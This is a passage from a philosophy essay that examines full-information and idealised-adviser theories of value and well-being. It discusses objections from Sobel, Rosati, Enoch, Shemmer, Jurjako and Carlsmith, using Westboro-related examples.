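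Amos's delight in disasters would then be one of his circumstances, because it doesn't depend on anything else he wants. Tubert accepts consequences like this. Pettit and Smith had hoped that an adviser could supply external reasons by wanting a person to do something he couldn't recognise as worth doing. Tubert replies that this conflicts with how their adviser treats the squash player, whom she sends off the court because she takes account of what the player is capable of. An adviser who does that consistently won't ask for things beyond the person's capacities, so her advice will yield only reasons that Williams would have allowed.

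Nothing so far ensures that the adviser means well. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares the adviser to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects what suits him, which may not be good for his neighbour. Similarly, if a fully informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that the informed self was perverse, not that hard work was good for the actual self. Philosophers can't simply stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the adviser's wishes were supposed to explain what is good for that person.

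Railton's wording could avoid this problem, since Lonnie-Plus imagines being in Lonnie's condition and so has a selfish motive to choose well. But to take Lonnie's place, he would have to lose nearly everything he knows. David Sobel suggested in 1994 that a fully informed self might view such a loss much as people view the prospect of severe brain damage, and might prefer to be dead. Even if that preference were sensible for Lonnie-Plus, it would be terrible advice for Lonnie.

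### How the facts are presented

Brandt and Railton both want the idealised person to have the facts vividly in mind. Velleman objects to Brandt that she must represent the facts somehow, such as in words or pictures, and that what she ends up wanting may depend on how she represents them. For example, she can picture a Westboro picket accurately and vividly from across the road, as a short line of people holding signs, or from the car behind the hearse, as strangers celebrating her brother's death.

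Requiring the adviser to go through every accurate representation doesn't obviously help, because a few of them may drown out the rest. Allan Gibbard imagined an honest civil servant who would start taking bribes if he dwelt often and vividly enough on what the money could buy. He isn't missing any facts, and it is hard to believe that dwelling on those purchases would make him a better judge of what to do.

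The objection does little harm when a person wants one thing as a means to another. Lonnie wants to feel better, and milk won't help him however he pictures it. The objection does more harm to verdicts about what is worth wanting for its own sake, because the person has no further aim by which to judge the pictures, and these are the verdicts a theory of value most needs. Lewis's requirement of imaginative acquaintance doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a person can fully imagine the same funeral from more than one seat.

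### Living every life

An adviser on how to live has to know what the available lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that reports won't always be enough, for much the same reason that no description would prepare Paul's would-be vampire for life as a vampire. But Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation, doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important way, so he thought an adviser with enough ordinary factual knowledge could assess a life without living it. If he is wrong, the adviser has to live each life herself, and Sobel considers two ways she might do so.

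The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but the earlier lives would alter the later ones. Sobel mentions the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. An adviser who has already been a jazz pianist and a barrister can farm and pray in the same way, but she can't have that life, because not knowing the alternatives is part of it. She could live it first, but many other lives also depend on some kind of innocence, and only one life can come first.

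Alternatively, she could forget each life before the next begins, so that she experiences each one as someone who has known no other. But she couldn't rank the lives while living them, because she would remember only the current one. If all her memories return at the end, she looks back on Amish farm life as someone who has also been a pianist. She may find its certainties stifling, although they comforted her at the time. She can't treat either reaction as the informed one without already having a standpoint from which to judge both.

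Sobel later described a careful test of which ice cream flavour a person likes best. The testers could cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions work because the same person, with the same tastes, tries every flavour. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that anything similar is possible for lives. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice doesn't change what a person likes, but each of those lives cultivates some sensibilities and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

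Railton hoped to reach full information in small steps. We can often say how one new belief would change what someone wants, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a long series of such changes might add up to A+. He saw that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, and he called that a big "if". Ten pieces of information can be learned in 3,628,800 orders.

Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. Some people do compare very different lives they have led, and Phelps-Roper does so with some authority. But she compares life inside and outside Westboro as someone who left, and Drain compares them as someone who joined. If two lives can produce two standpoints, it is hard to be confident that an adviser with experience of thousands of lives would have only one standpoint.

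### Whether the person would care

Rosati also argues that even if an ideal adviser were possible, her wishes might mean nothing to the person she advises. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how this feels to the friends, the woman's adviser must be able to feel for them, and may then want the woman to be more tactful. If the woman can't feel for her friends in this way, she may not care what her adviser wants. She seems no more bound by the adviser's wish than a woman who hates chocolate is bound to order chocolate pie because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

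The pie is the easier case. An adviser who knew that the woman hated chocolate wouldn't recommend it, because her tastes are among the circumstances the advice has to fit. It is much harder to say whether a lack of empathy is another such circumstance or a defect that the advice should correct. If the adviser treats it as a circumstance, the friends' discomfort matters only to the extent that the blunt woman loses something by it, such as their company. To treat it as a defect, the adviser needs a standard that makes it one, and the blunt woman doesn't share that standard.

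Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes a person undergoes in becoming fully informed are beneficial. This reply is awkward for a subjectivist, who can't call a change beneficial until the adviser's wishes have determined what benefits the person. His other, more useful suggestion is to count a person's ideals, including her ideas about what kind of person to be, among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be a better friend, her adviser's empathy serves something she already cares about, which gives her a reason to listen. Amos has no such ideal, so the suggestion doesn't give him that reason.

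Loeb thinks full-information theories have survived so many counterexamples because they appeal to two strong intuitions, that a person's values must have some power to motivate her and that someone who knows more is better placed to say what those values are. He argues that no single theory can accommodate both. The objections about empathy suggest why the intuitions conflict. What the adviser learns may both improve her judgement and distance her from what motivates the person she advises.

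He also objects that learning enough would take a human being many lifetimes. Defenders can reply by making the adviser superhuman, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does when he imagines a version of himself the size of a galaxy. But this reply makes the conflict worse, because Loeb appeals to the laws of human psychology, and an adviser not bound by them would be harder to predict and harder to recognise as oneself.

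### Asking less of the adviser

Sobel's adviser has to rank every life open to a person, but someone choosing between running a farm and training as a nurse only needs those two compared. The adviser could try the two lives in both possible orders. If nursing seems better to her whichever life she leads first, the order didn't produce the verdict. If the verdict changes with the order, the subjectivist can say that neither life is better for the person. A theory of someone's good needn't rank every pair of lives. A life with constant toothache is worse than the same life without it, even if no adviser could rank a monk's life against a sailor's.

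Comparisons in pairs may not produce a ranking, though. The adviser might prefer farming to nursing, nursing to sailing, and sailing to farming. Counting wins would leave the three lives tied, because each wins one comparison. The theory would still be coherent, but someone with all three options could not use it to choose among them.

Another reply is that the adviser needn't be perfect. People make sensible judgements about holidays and careers without comparing them with complete accuracy. An adviser who remembered the farm a little unfairly might still be right that nursing was better. This reply suits a realist better than a subjectivist, because a subjectivist has no independent fact for the adviser to get roughly right. A subjectivist can call an adviser imperfect only by comparing her with a better one, so the better one must be possible, at least as a limit that improving advisers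 would approach.

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observes that Sobel and Rosati attack theories that require full information, and that a theory that requires less might escape their objections. Norlin suggests that the adviser could know only what the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. An adviser who differs from Williams's drinker only in knowing about the petrol is hardly a stranger to him. But it isn't clear how much information the adviser should have. A natural limit is to include only facts that would change what the person wants, but this includes the civil servant's daydreams about bribes. Murphy treats the objections to idealisation as difficulties, not decisive arguments, and uses them to motivate a theory on which a person's actual desires determine her good.

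Railton suggests a different economy. If psychologists had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, they could combine it with facts about Lonnie to work out his interests, and Lonnie-Plus could drop out. It would then no longer matter whether one mind could hold all the facts. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that such an account can explain what is good for a person in itself. In his example, David is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for him in itself, so that idealised David would want him to go. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell this, and finds each answer unsatisfactory:

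- If we can tell only because we already know that music is good for David, the account is circular.
- If we can tell because David loves music now, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent.
- If we can tell because David would come to love music once he was idealised, it is unclear why that gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, any reason to go.

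Railton has answers to the charges of circularity and dependence. A definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it to David. Railton wanted a person's good to be independent of what anyone thinks it is, but he always let it depend on the person's psychological make-up. The problem about the David who feels nothing for music is harder to answer, because it is another form of Rosati's worry about authority. Removing the adviser doesn't solve it, since the psychologists' theory would still describe what David would want after changes he hasn't undergone.

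Shemmer tries to keep the adviser close to the person by limiting what she may recommend. He imagines a man about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, thinking it is gin. The adviser wants him not to want it. But if he learns nothing new, she is unreasonably hoping that his desire will vanish for no reason he could see. If she supposes instead that he has all of her information, he becomes identical to her, and the difference between advice and example disappears. So Shemmer has her suppose only that the man learns what she wants him to want. She may then recommend a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on learning that she wants him to have it. That requires a justification that he, or at least someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle understand.

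The advice about the lemonade passes, because evidence could show the man what is in the glass, and he already dislikes it. Shemmer thinks this version can avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Advice that rests on public evidence and the person's own aims presumably doesn't need an adviser who has lived every life.

But the limit excludes a lot. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Her experience caused her preference, but in Shemmer's view that experience doesn't justify the man in adopting the preference, because vanilla isn't a means to anything he wants. She can't appeal to his general desire for pleasure, because Shemmer thinks the theory was supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are. By the same reasoning, Sobel's adviser couldn't recommend pineapple, though such cases were much of the reason for consulting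 idealised selves.

In another of Shemmer's cases, a man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. Most people would say a good drama would have been better for him. His adviser knows that a drama would have been better but couldn't have justified this to him beforehand, because he wanted a good action film and the Bond film was one.

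Shemmer may be asking for too much here. If most people with similar tastes had left the film wishing they had seen a drama, the man could have learned that from public evidence. The appeal to his enjoyment also need not be circular, because a man who goes to the cinema to be entertained already has that aim, whatever the right theory of pleasure is.

This answer doesn't extend to Shemmer's hardest case, a man whose hatred of gay people reflects his deepest feelings and not just his beliefs. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man and has come to respect gay people. This adviser thinks the prejudice is keeping the actual man from a happier life, and most readers would agree. But the actual man would conclude that the island had driven his adviser insane, and he would dismiss anyone else who reported the same change as a liar or a pervert. Shemmer concludes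 that we must give up either the theory or our intuitions about what is good for this man. Amos's case is similar. An adviser who had sat with the bereaved could describe their grief to him accurately, but she couldn't connect it to anything he wants, so by Shemmer's rule she couldn't reasonably want him to mourn.

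## Why an idealised verdict should have authority

Even if we knew exactly what a fully informed Amos would want, the actual Amos could still ask why that should outrank what he wants now. Step 3 of the argument for idealised values is the claim that it does. A realist can explain this by saying that the informed Amos is better placed to notice what is valuable. A subjectivist can't give that explanation, because she holds that the informed Amos's verdict is what makes things valuable for Amos.

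### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turned this difficulty into an objection to every theory on which idealised responses constitute value. Someone who wants to know the time should use a watch with a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a neglected watch may show the wrong time. Suppose instead that the time were whatever the watch showed. If the hands stopped at ten past four, it would be ten past four. Any reading would be correct, because "that this is the reading would make it right", so a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate.

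If Phelps-Roper's feelings about a stranger's death detect how bad it is, she has good reason to make them more reliable by informing herself and exercising her imagination, much as she would change the battery in a measuring device. But if her feelings make the death bad or good, it is hard to see what was defective about her delight in it. The subjectivist replies that only her improved feelings make it bad or good, and Enoch asks why they count as an improvement.

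Subjectivists may still have an answer to the watch example. Votes make someone mayor rather than detect who the mayor already was, but a town has good reasons to throw out forged ballots. Enoch claims only that the reason for improving a watch doesn't apply to a procedure that constitutes a fact, so he looks for other reasons subjectivists might give.

### Right answers and ordinary practice

One reason to give idealised desires authority is that they give better answers. A theory that gave authority to every actual desire would imply that Williams's drinker should swallow the petrol. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised theories get every case right, but he doesn't think this is enough, because a theory that listed all the good things and defined value as being on the list would also get every case right without explaining anything. He suspects that subjectivists start from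 actual desires, meet counterexamples and then add idealisation as a patch.

Sobel finds this diagnosis surprising. Critics constantly complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, so a philosopher who wanted to rig a theory would hardly choose that person's desires as the standard. But philosophers can also adjust a theory one case at a time to get the answers they want. They began asking for the idealised self's advice, instead of copying its desires, largely because copying gave the wrong answer in cases like the angry squash player's. A wrong answer often leads people to a reason they had overlooked, so this doesn't discredit the change, but philosophers still have to supply the reason.

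David Lewis looked for a reason to give idealised verdicts authority in the way people ordinarily justify judgements of value. Someone who wonders whether a quiet life would suit her tries to imagine it more fully, and she trusts her response more once she has. The idealising theory seems only to spell out what she is doing. Enoch agrees that people do this, but thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps without noticing, that imagination helps them detect values that exist independently of their responses. That belief would explain what they do even if it were false.

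Enoch illustrates the point with an imaginary theory of religious duty. Its defenders are atheists who say that an act is religiously required if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Believers may well seek out the same conditions, but they do so because they expect to learn what God wants. The atheists can't justify their definition by pointing to this practice, because they reject the belief that makes sense of it. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the same position when they appeal to our habit of thinking things over.

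They can avoid this by admitting that they are proposing a revision. On this approach, people are wrong to believe in independent values, but they could still use words like "good" for most of the same purposes if the words referred to idealised responses instead. Enoch concedes that his argument does not refute this proposal, and he officially concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to justify idealising. As Sobel observes, this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Railton and other leading subjectivists offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

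The revision makes the argument from changed minds harder to defend, though. Phelps-Roper came to think that rejoicing at deaths had been wrong all along. If Enoch is right about ordinary thought, she took herself to have discovered something that didn't depend on anyone's responses. Revisionists have to say that she instead learned how she would respond with more imagination, and explain why that is a good enough substitute.

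### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel thinks subjectivists can justify idealising without revising their view. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In a sense she wants this marriage, but her desire is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be", which she couldn't have. If things are good for people because people want them, it matters whether she wants the marriage itself or something she has mistaken for it. Accurate information, including a sense of what the marriage would feel like, would correct her mistake.

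Sobel's example of a man who has never tasted pineapple fits the same pattern. The man's present indifference isn't a verdict on the taste, because he doesn't know what it is like. If he tries some and wants more, his new desire is a response to the pineapple as it is. Sobel concludes that requiring information is part of the subjectivist's original idea, and that subjectivists who discount uninformed desires aren't relying on an independent standard of value.

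The ice-cream test, in which the tasters clean their palates and vary the order of the flavours, is meant to show that such a procedure needn't be rigged. The testers could run it blind, and none needs a view about which flavour ought to win. They do try to track what each flavour is like to eat, but that is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value. On Sobel's account, the information tracks what an option is like, and the desire that the person then forms constitutes its value for her. Changing the watch's battery therefore has a counterpart only in the work that the person does before she forms the desire.

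An anonymous referee for the article raised a good objection to the example. The taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so the test may only tell her how to get it. That wouldn't support letting information change what she wants for its own sake. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this objection, because when Donald Hubin proposed giving authority only to what people actually want for its own sake, Enoch demanded a justification for that restriction too. Enoch is therefore asking for more than the referee was, but someone else could still raise the referee's objection.

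Enoch also argues that a subjectivist ought to start from actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both to be concerns about people as they actually are. He admits that much of his argument depends on this, because if the concerns had been neutral between actual and hypothetical responses, the better answers that come from idealising would have been reason enough to idealise.

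Sobel replies that Railton's concern counts against actual desires. An addict may feel that his own craving is alien to him, but a visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't worry that their answer will give her alien desires. Williams asked only that a reason be capable of moving someone who deliberates soundly, because he wanted to allow that people sometimes ignore their reasons. Sobel seems right that actual desires have no special claim here, but the restaurant example is an easy case because the visitor already wants a good dinner. The blunt woman whose adviser has learned to feel for her friends might find her adviser's wishes thoroughly alien.

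### What accuracy leaves out

Sobel's justification works best for plain mistakes about an option and only partly covers vivid imagination. Someone who can state that a funeral picket distresses the family, but hasn't imagined their distress, doesn't know much about what she is doing, so accuracy requires some imagination. But the need for accuracy doesn't determine whether she should imagine the picket from across the road or from the car behind the hearse. It also doesn't determine how long Gibbard's civil servant should spend picturing what bribes would buy and how long picturing his disgrace.

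Some accurate forecasts may also be impossible. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses its justification to the extent that it can't provide them, so the difficulties he raised in 1994 about living every life still matter to him.

Requiring an idealised self to have coherent desires needs a different defence from requiring her to be fully informed. Suppose the idealised self in Michael Smith's account knows everything about her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the train, and wants to help only the first two. Her desires might be more coherent if she cared about the stranger as well, but she isn't mistaken about what he is like.

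Sobel mentions an argument that might help the subjectivist. Desires can't be true or false, but we can use reason to find out the facts, so desires formed in the light of all the facts are as rational as desires can be. A subjectivist could add that rationality also demands coherence. Sobel doesn't rely on the argument, partly because neither Williams nor Lewis required an idealised person to know everything. Hallvard Lillehammer has objected that the argument uses a norm of rationality to justify the idealisation. A subjectivist who hoped to explain every norm by people's desires would then have a norm that those desires don't explain.

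Accuracy gives no reason to discount unwanted desires. Lewis's addict may know exactly what the drug is like and what it does to him, and still crave it. Lewis discounts the craving because the addict wishes he didn't have it. Smith asked why that wish should prevail when the craving is stronger. Rosati's proposal that a person's own concerns help to settle which idealisations count offers an answer, because the addict himself disowns the craving. But the proposal can also conflict with Sobel's requirement. A member of Westboro who regards sympathy as a temptation might disown any desire he gained by imagining the mourners, however accurately he imagined them.

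In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejects Sobel's reply and again asks subjectivists why they count some responses and not others. One could extend this complaint by asking why an accurately directed desire should have more authority than any other. Accurate beliefs are better than inaccurate ones because beliefs aim at the truth, but most subjectivists deny that desires have a comparable aim. Sobel can reply that the question is whether the marriage would be good for the woman, so a desire for an imaginary marriage is irrelevant. That seems sufficient in her case, but it doesn't explain why desires should be made coherent or why disowned cravings should be excluded. It therefore justifies much less idealisation than most philosophical proposals require.

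### Colour and daylight

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) defends idealisation by comparing reasons with colours. He holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. Ronny loves dancing and Bradley doesn't, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronny to go but not for Bradley. Jurjako counts a person as rational, roughly, if she avoids defeating her own concerns, keeps track of her surroundings and uses her capacity to reflect.

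Research on vision casts doubt on the common view that redness belongs to the surface of a thing. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike, and hues form a circle although wavelengths form a line. Some philosophers conclude that a thing is red because it tends to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. Others still defend the common view, but Jurjako needs only the possibility that colours depend on us in this way.

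Suppose a woman sees a car under orange street lamps and is inclined to call it blue. Even if colours depend on how things look to people, she has good reason to wait for daylight, because the car may look different then. Enoch claimed that even a revisionist can't justify idealisation as a way of tracking the truth. Jurjako replies that this confuses two kinds of independence. The car's colour must be independent of how it looks to her now, or she couldn't be wrong about it, but it needn't be independent of how the car would look to anyone in any light.

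This reply is good but incomplete. It explains why someone who already accepts that daylight fixes colours should wait for daylight, but not why daylight fixes them and street lamps don't. With colours, that is easy to explain. Jurjako suggests that colour vision evolved because it helped animals recognise food and mates, which it does most reliably by day. People also see colours in much the same way, so they seldom disagree about which light to use.

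It is much less clear which conditions play the role of daylight for values. Jurjako acknowledges that people's reasons vary more than their colour vision, but he sets the difference aside because he is comparing only the structure of the two accounts. The difference still matters to anyone who has to choose the conditions. Phelps-Roper might say that the mourners' perspective is the best one for seeing a funeral, while her former church might say that grief distorts it. Choosing the conditions in which evaluations served our ancestors best would not help much either, since those conditions might include fierce loyalty to one's own group and indifference to strangers.

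Jurjako also defends idealising on the more general ground that people can be wrong about their reasons. He borrows an example from Crispin Wright, in which a politician's quip seems funny only to listeners who misheard the heckler's question. Few people think jokes are funny independently of what amuses anyone, yet people readily say these listeners were wrong to find the quip funny. So a practice can distinguish how things seem from how they are without assuming realism.

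The example weakens Enoch's claim that our practice of thinking things over commits us to independent values. But the possibility of error doesn't settle which idealisation to choose, because error is possible even under an arbitrary one. If a person's good were whatever she would want after three sleepless nights, she could be mistaken about it now. Correct hearing is a sensible requirement because the listeners are laughing at a joke the politician didn't make, which is the same point Sobel makes about the object of a desire.

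### Whether a revision is worth making

Jurjako offers his account either as a revision of ordinary thought or as an interpretation of it. He supports the interpretation by citing surveys in which people seem undecided between realism and its rivals. For instance, Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite found that many participants counted assisted suicide as a moral issue but treated disagreement about it as a matter of personal opinion. The participants took a more objective view of some other issues.

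Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that such answers reveal much. Researchers often ask whether two people who disagree about an act could both be right. A participant who says yes may only mean that the act is permissible in some situations and not in others, which any realist would accept. Jurjako (2026) replies in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* that neutral answers would serve his purpose, because Enoch had claimed that ordinary thought is committed to realism. But Enoch based that claim on what people's arguments presuppose, and said that their explicit views about the nature of value carry little weight. Neutral answers therefore wouldn't refute his claim, though they wouldn't support it either.

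Sun has a separate worry about revision. He agrees with Jurjako that reasons depend on people's responses, but suspects that we have a concept of moral reasons because some things seem to matter whatever anyone wants. He asks why we shouldn't give up the concept if nothing matters in that way. Attila Tanyi similarly objected that people can change their theory of colour without losing anything important, but a similar change in their theory of reasons might leave reasons with no authority. Jurjako expects moral practice to survive because social creatures benefit from shared rules, though he calls this a hunch. The hunch is plausible, but the usefulness of shared rules doesn't explain why Amos should defer to his informed self, especially if he can follow the rules in public and enjoy disasters at home.

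### Doing without an idealised self

Another way to avoid Enoch's challenge is to stop idealising. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler subjectivism can do without idealisation. Williams's drinker has no good reason to drink the petrol, because it won't satisfy his basic desire for a gin and tonic. We don't need to ask what an improved version of him would want, and asking might even mislead us. If the drinker reflected on how dishonest waiters can be, he might become too frightened to drink in a bar again, but his actual desire for gin would be as good a reason as before.

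Jurjako replies that judging what is advisable for the drinker already involves taking up a better-informed standpoint, and that an adviser can know about the petrol without acquiring the fear. The two views agree about this case, but Reitsma's seems more economical, since the contents of the glass explain why the drinker shouldn't drink and the adviser adds nothing to that explanation. The views differ when someone's basic desires change. If Phelps-Roper's joy at disasters rested on no further desire, information about how to satisfy her desires couldn't show that the joy was a mistake. Jurjako points out that people's motives include ideals, and that they sometimes give up even basic desires after reflecting on them. He sees no reason to give special authority to the desires that happen to be basic now. That is fair, but it doesn't yet show why the desires that replace them should have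 more authority.

### Reflection as evidence and as the source of value

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that subjectivists can't explain why people should inform themselves before important decisions. On his view, someone considering a job should find out whether it is dull because dullness is a reason to avoid it, whatever she would want. Jurjako answers that its dullness can give her a reason because she would mind it. Both views explain why she should find out, so the advice to learn more before deciding doesn't favour either subjectivism or Parfit's realism.

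The difference shows when reflection produces a shocking verdict. Suppose that Phelps-Roper, after learning every relevant fact and imagining every mourner, would rejoice at deaths again. A realist could take this as a sign that something had gone wrong with the reflection, because she treats the verdict as evidence and can weigh it against her other evidence, including her present conviction that such joy is cruel.

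Realists have their own problem. Sharon Street and others have argued that natural selection shaped human evaluations by their effects on survival and reproduction, whether or not those evaluations matched any independent values. If so, further reflection might only make people's errors more consistent. Sun notes that some realists can resist this argument. If wrongness is just causing unnecessary harm, people often notice it, and it helps to explain their moral beliefs. But this reply relies on a substantive view about what is wrong, which Amos doesn't share.

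A subjectivist can't discount the shocking verdict in this way. She may check whether Phelps-Roper really had the facts right or had left some mourners out. Once she is satisfied that the reflection met her conditions, she has to accept the verdict, because on her theory such a verdict can't be mistaken. If she changes the conditions because she dislikes the verdict, she is using her present judgement to settle what she had left to the idealised self. She therefore needs a reason for each condition that doesn't depend on the verdicts it produces.

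Sobel's reason does meet that standard. C.G.'s appeal to Phelps-Roper's imagination gave her a more accurate idea of what the rejoicing was, so on Sobel's account her later attitude to it should count for more. But Amos could form the same idea and go on rejoicing, and the account would then give his joy just as much authority over what is good for him.

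## Which procedure of reflection, and whether its results agree

Accurate information is the condition that a subjectivist can best defend, but it doesn't settle how long Amos should reflect, in what order he should learn things, what mood he should be in, or how he should resolve conflicts among his desires. These choices matter only if sensible ways of making them lead to different verdicts. Such differences would threaten step 4 of the argument, which requires either one best perspective or a set of best perspectives that agree.

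### Who chooses the procedure

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, who had treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about the nature of value, argued that subjectivists have no satisfactory way to choose a procedure of reflection, whether they define it without mentioning a person's attitudes or choose it based on her present or idealised attitudes.

A definition that ignores her attitudes would probably rely on full information. Carlsmith sees the appeal, because full information would correct plain mistakes like the one Williams's drinker makes. A person who knew everything would also have no reason to put off a decision in case she learned something new.

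Many conflicts would remain even with full information, however. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. To be consistent, he must give up at least one of these beliefs, but no fact about suits or charities determines which. He needs a way of weighing general principles against judgements about cases. He might borrow one from science, where a preference for simple theories has often worked well, but Carlsmith asks why a method that finds the truth in physics should govern a subject in which, according to the subjectivist, there is no independent truth to find. The facts also don't show that people reflect better when calm than when angry, so a subjectivist who builds calm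 into the procedure has already made a value judgement.

In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) calls a set of desires an *admissible successor* to a person's present desires if she could reach it by correcting her beliefs and deliberating without rational error. He thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires have more than one admissible successor. Many general desires could unify the same particular desires, just as many theories can fit the same observations.

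One of Hubin's examples can illustrate this. A man wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could tidy up his desires by starting to want blackberries and ceasing to want oranges, so that he likes every berry and no citrus fruit. Or he could start to want both blackberries and tangerines, so that he likes all five fruits. Either way he makes two changes, but he ends up wanting oranges only in the second case. Hubin himself uses the example to ask what mistake the man was making before he tidied anything up.

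If the facts don't determine which procedure to use, a subjectivist could perhaps let the person's own preferences decide. Giovanni may trust his judgements about particular cases more than any principle, and reflecting that way would at least make the procedure his own. But people are often as divided about how to think as they are about what to value. Telling a committee that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it by the best method doesn't help, because the members disagree about which method is best. Giovanni's preference might also depend on his recent experience, so that he favours principles after reading philosophy and cases after a week with his grandchildren.

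If a person's present attitudes determine the right procedure for reflection, she also can't be mistaken about that procedure. A member of Westboro might think that the right way to reflect is to pray, study scripture with the elders and avoid outsiders. Phelps-Roper was doing something like this in 2009, when she treated her pang at Brittany Murphy's death as an error. On this view, her procedure would have been right because she thought it was, even though it might have kept her from the information that idealisation is supposed to provide. But people often criticise their methods of reflection because of the results. If Giovanni's way of reflecting led him to conclude that he could let the child drown, he might take that as a reason to reflect differently. A main attraction of idealising was that it allowed a person to be wrong about her values, but this version doesn't allow her to be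 wrong about the attitudes that control all the others.

Defining the right procedure as the one the Westboro member would choose if she were more idealised is circular, because she would have to go through the right procedure to become more idealised. A subjectivist could instead require *reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of her values, or of how she came by them, after examining them. A procedure would qualify if whoever completed it endorsed having done so. Carlsmith thinks this condition is too easy to meet. Someone who brainwashed a woman into caring only about paperclips could probably make her grateful for the brainwashing too. Phelps-Roper and Drain both endorse how they changed their minds, though they changed them in opposite directions.

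A more promising compromise is to go in small steps. A person starts with improvements she already endorses, such as getting some sleep and checking her facts, and then lets her slightly better self choose the next one. She approves of each step when she takes it, but so did Ines, who ended up with none of her original values.

It is also unclear where the steps should end. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, then wonders why not a hundred copies or a billion years, since more thought might always expose a mistake. In practice people reasonably stop when they run out of time, but a subjectivist is trying to say what makes things valuable. If she stops the process at an arbitrary point and another century of thought would have changed the verdict, then what is valuable is arbitrary too.

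### Insight and manipulation

Carlsmith gives an extreme example of how far such a process could go. He imagines a galaxy-sized version of himself, with full information and a mind large enough to hold it, describing its ideal world to his present self. In that world, light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something the present Carlsmith has no concept for. The larger self says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious. The present Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the larger self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

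A realist treats this as a problem about expertise, and she may not know whether such a mind is likely to detect something valuable that smaller minds miss. For a subjectivist, the larger self's verdict makes the light valuable for Carlsmith if the procedure was the right one. Otherwise it is only the opinion of a strange creature that used to be him. He knows that he would agree with the creature if he became it, but the same is true of many other creatures he could become.

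He compares this to enlarging the mind of a dog. Few owners deciding whether to put a dog down would feel bound by the wishes of a galaxy-sized intelligence grown from its brain. One could answer that people, unlike dogs, want to be better informed and often ask for advice, so a person's enlarged self has a claim that the dog's lacks. That seems a good answer, but it bases the claim on the person's present attitudes, and she may want to be better informed without wanting to become something she couldn't recognise.

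The same question arises about much smaller changes. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but if she read it, she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Her possible later selves can't settle which view is right, because each would be glad of the choice she had made.

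One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator can convince his audience of anything, their agreement is little evidence of the merits of what he said, whereas the novel may work only because of what is in it. Carlsmith thinks this test counts for something but isn't enough. People love their home towns largely because they grew up there, and most of them would have loved another town just as much, yet that doesn't look like brainwashing. The usual reason for distrusting the orator is that he would succeed even if what he said were false. A subjectivist can't give this reason, because she thinks there is no independent truth about what to value.

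It seems more useful to ask how the novel changes the altruist. It may show her that she gives to charity mainly to impress her friends, in which case she learns something about herself and can drop a motive she already dislikes. Or it may describe strangers' suffering so often and so flatly that she stops noticing it. She has good reason to welcome the first effect and resist the second, but she is relying on her present view that suffering deserves notice. An egoist who had finished the book might call the same change a recovery from a morbid preoccupation. So the altruist can distinguish insight from manipulation, but a subjectivist can't use that distinction to define a person's values without assuming some of those values.

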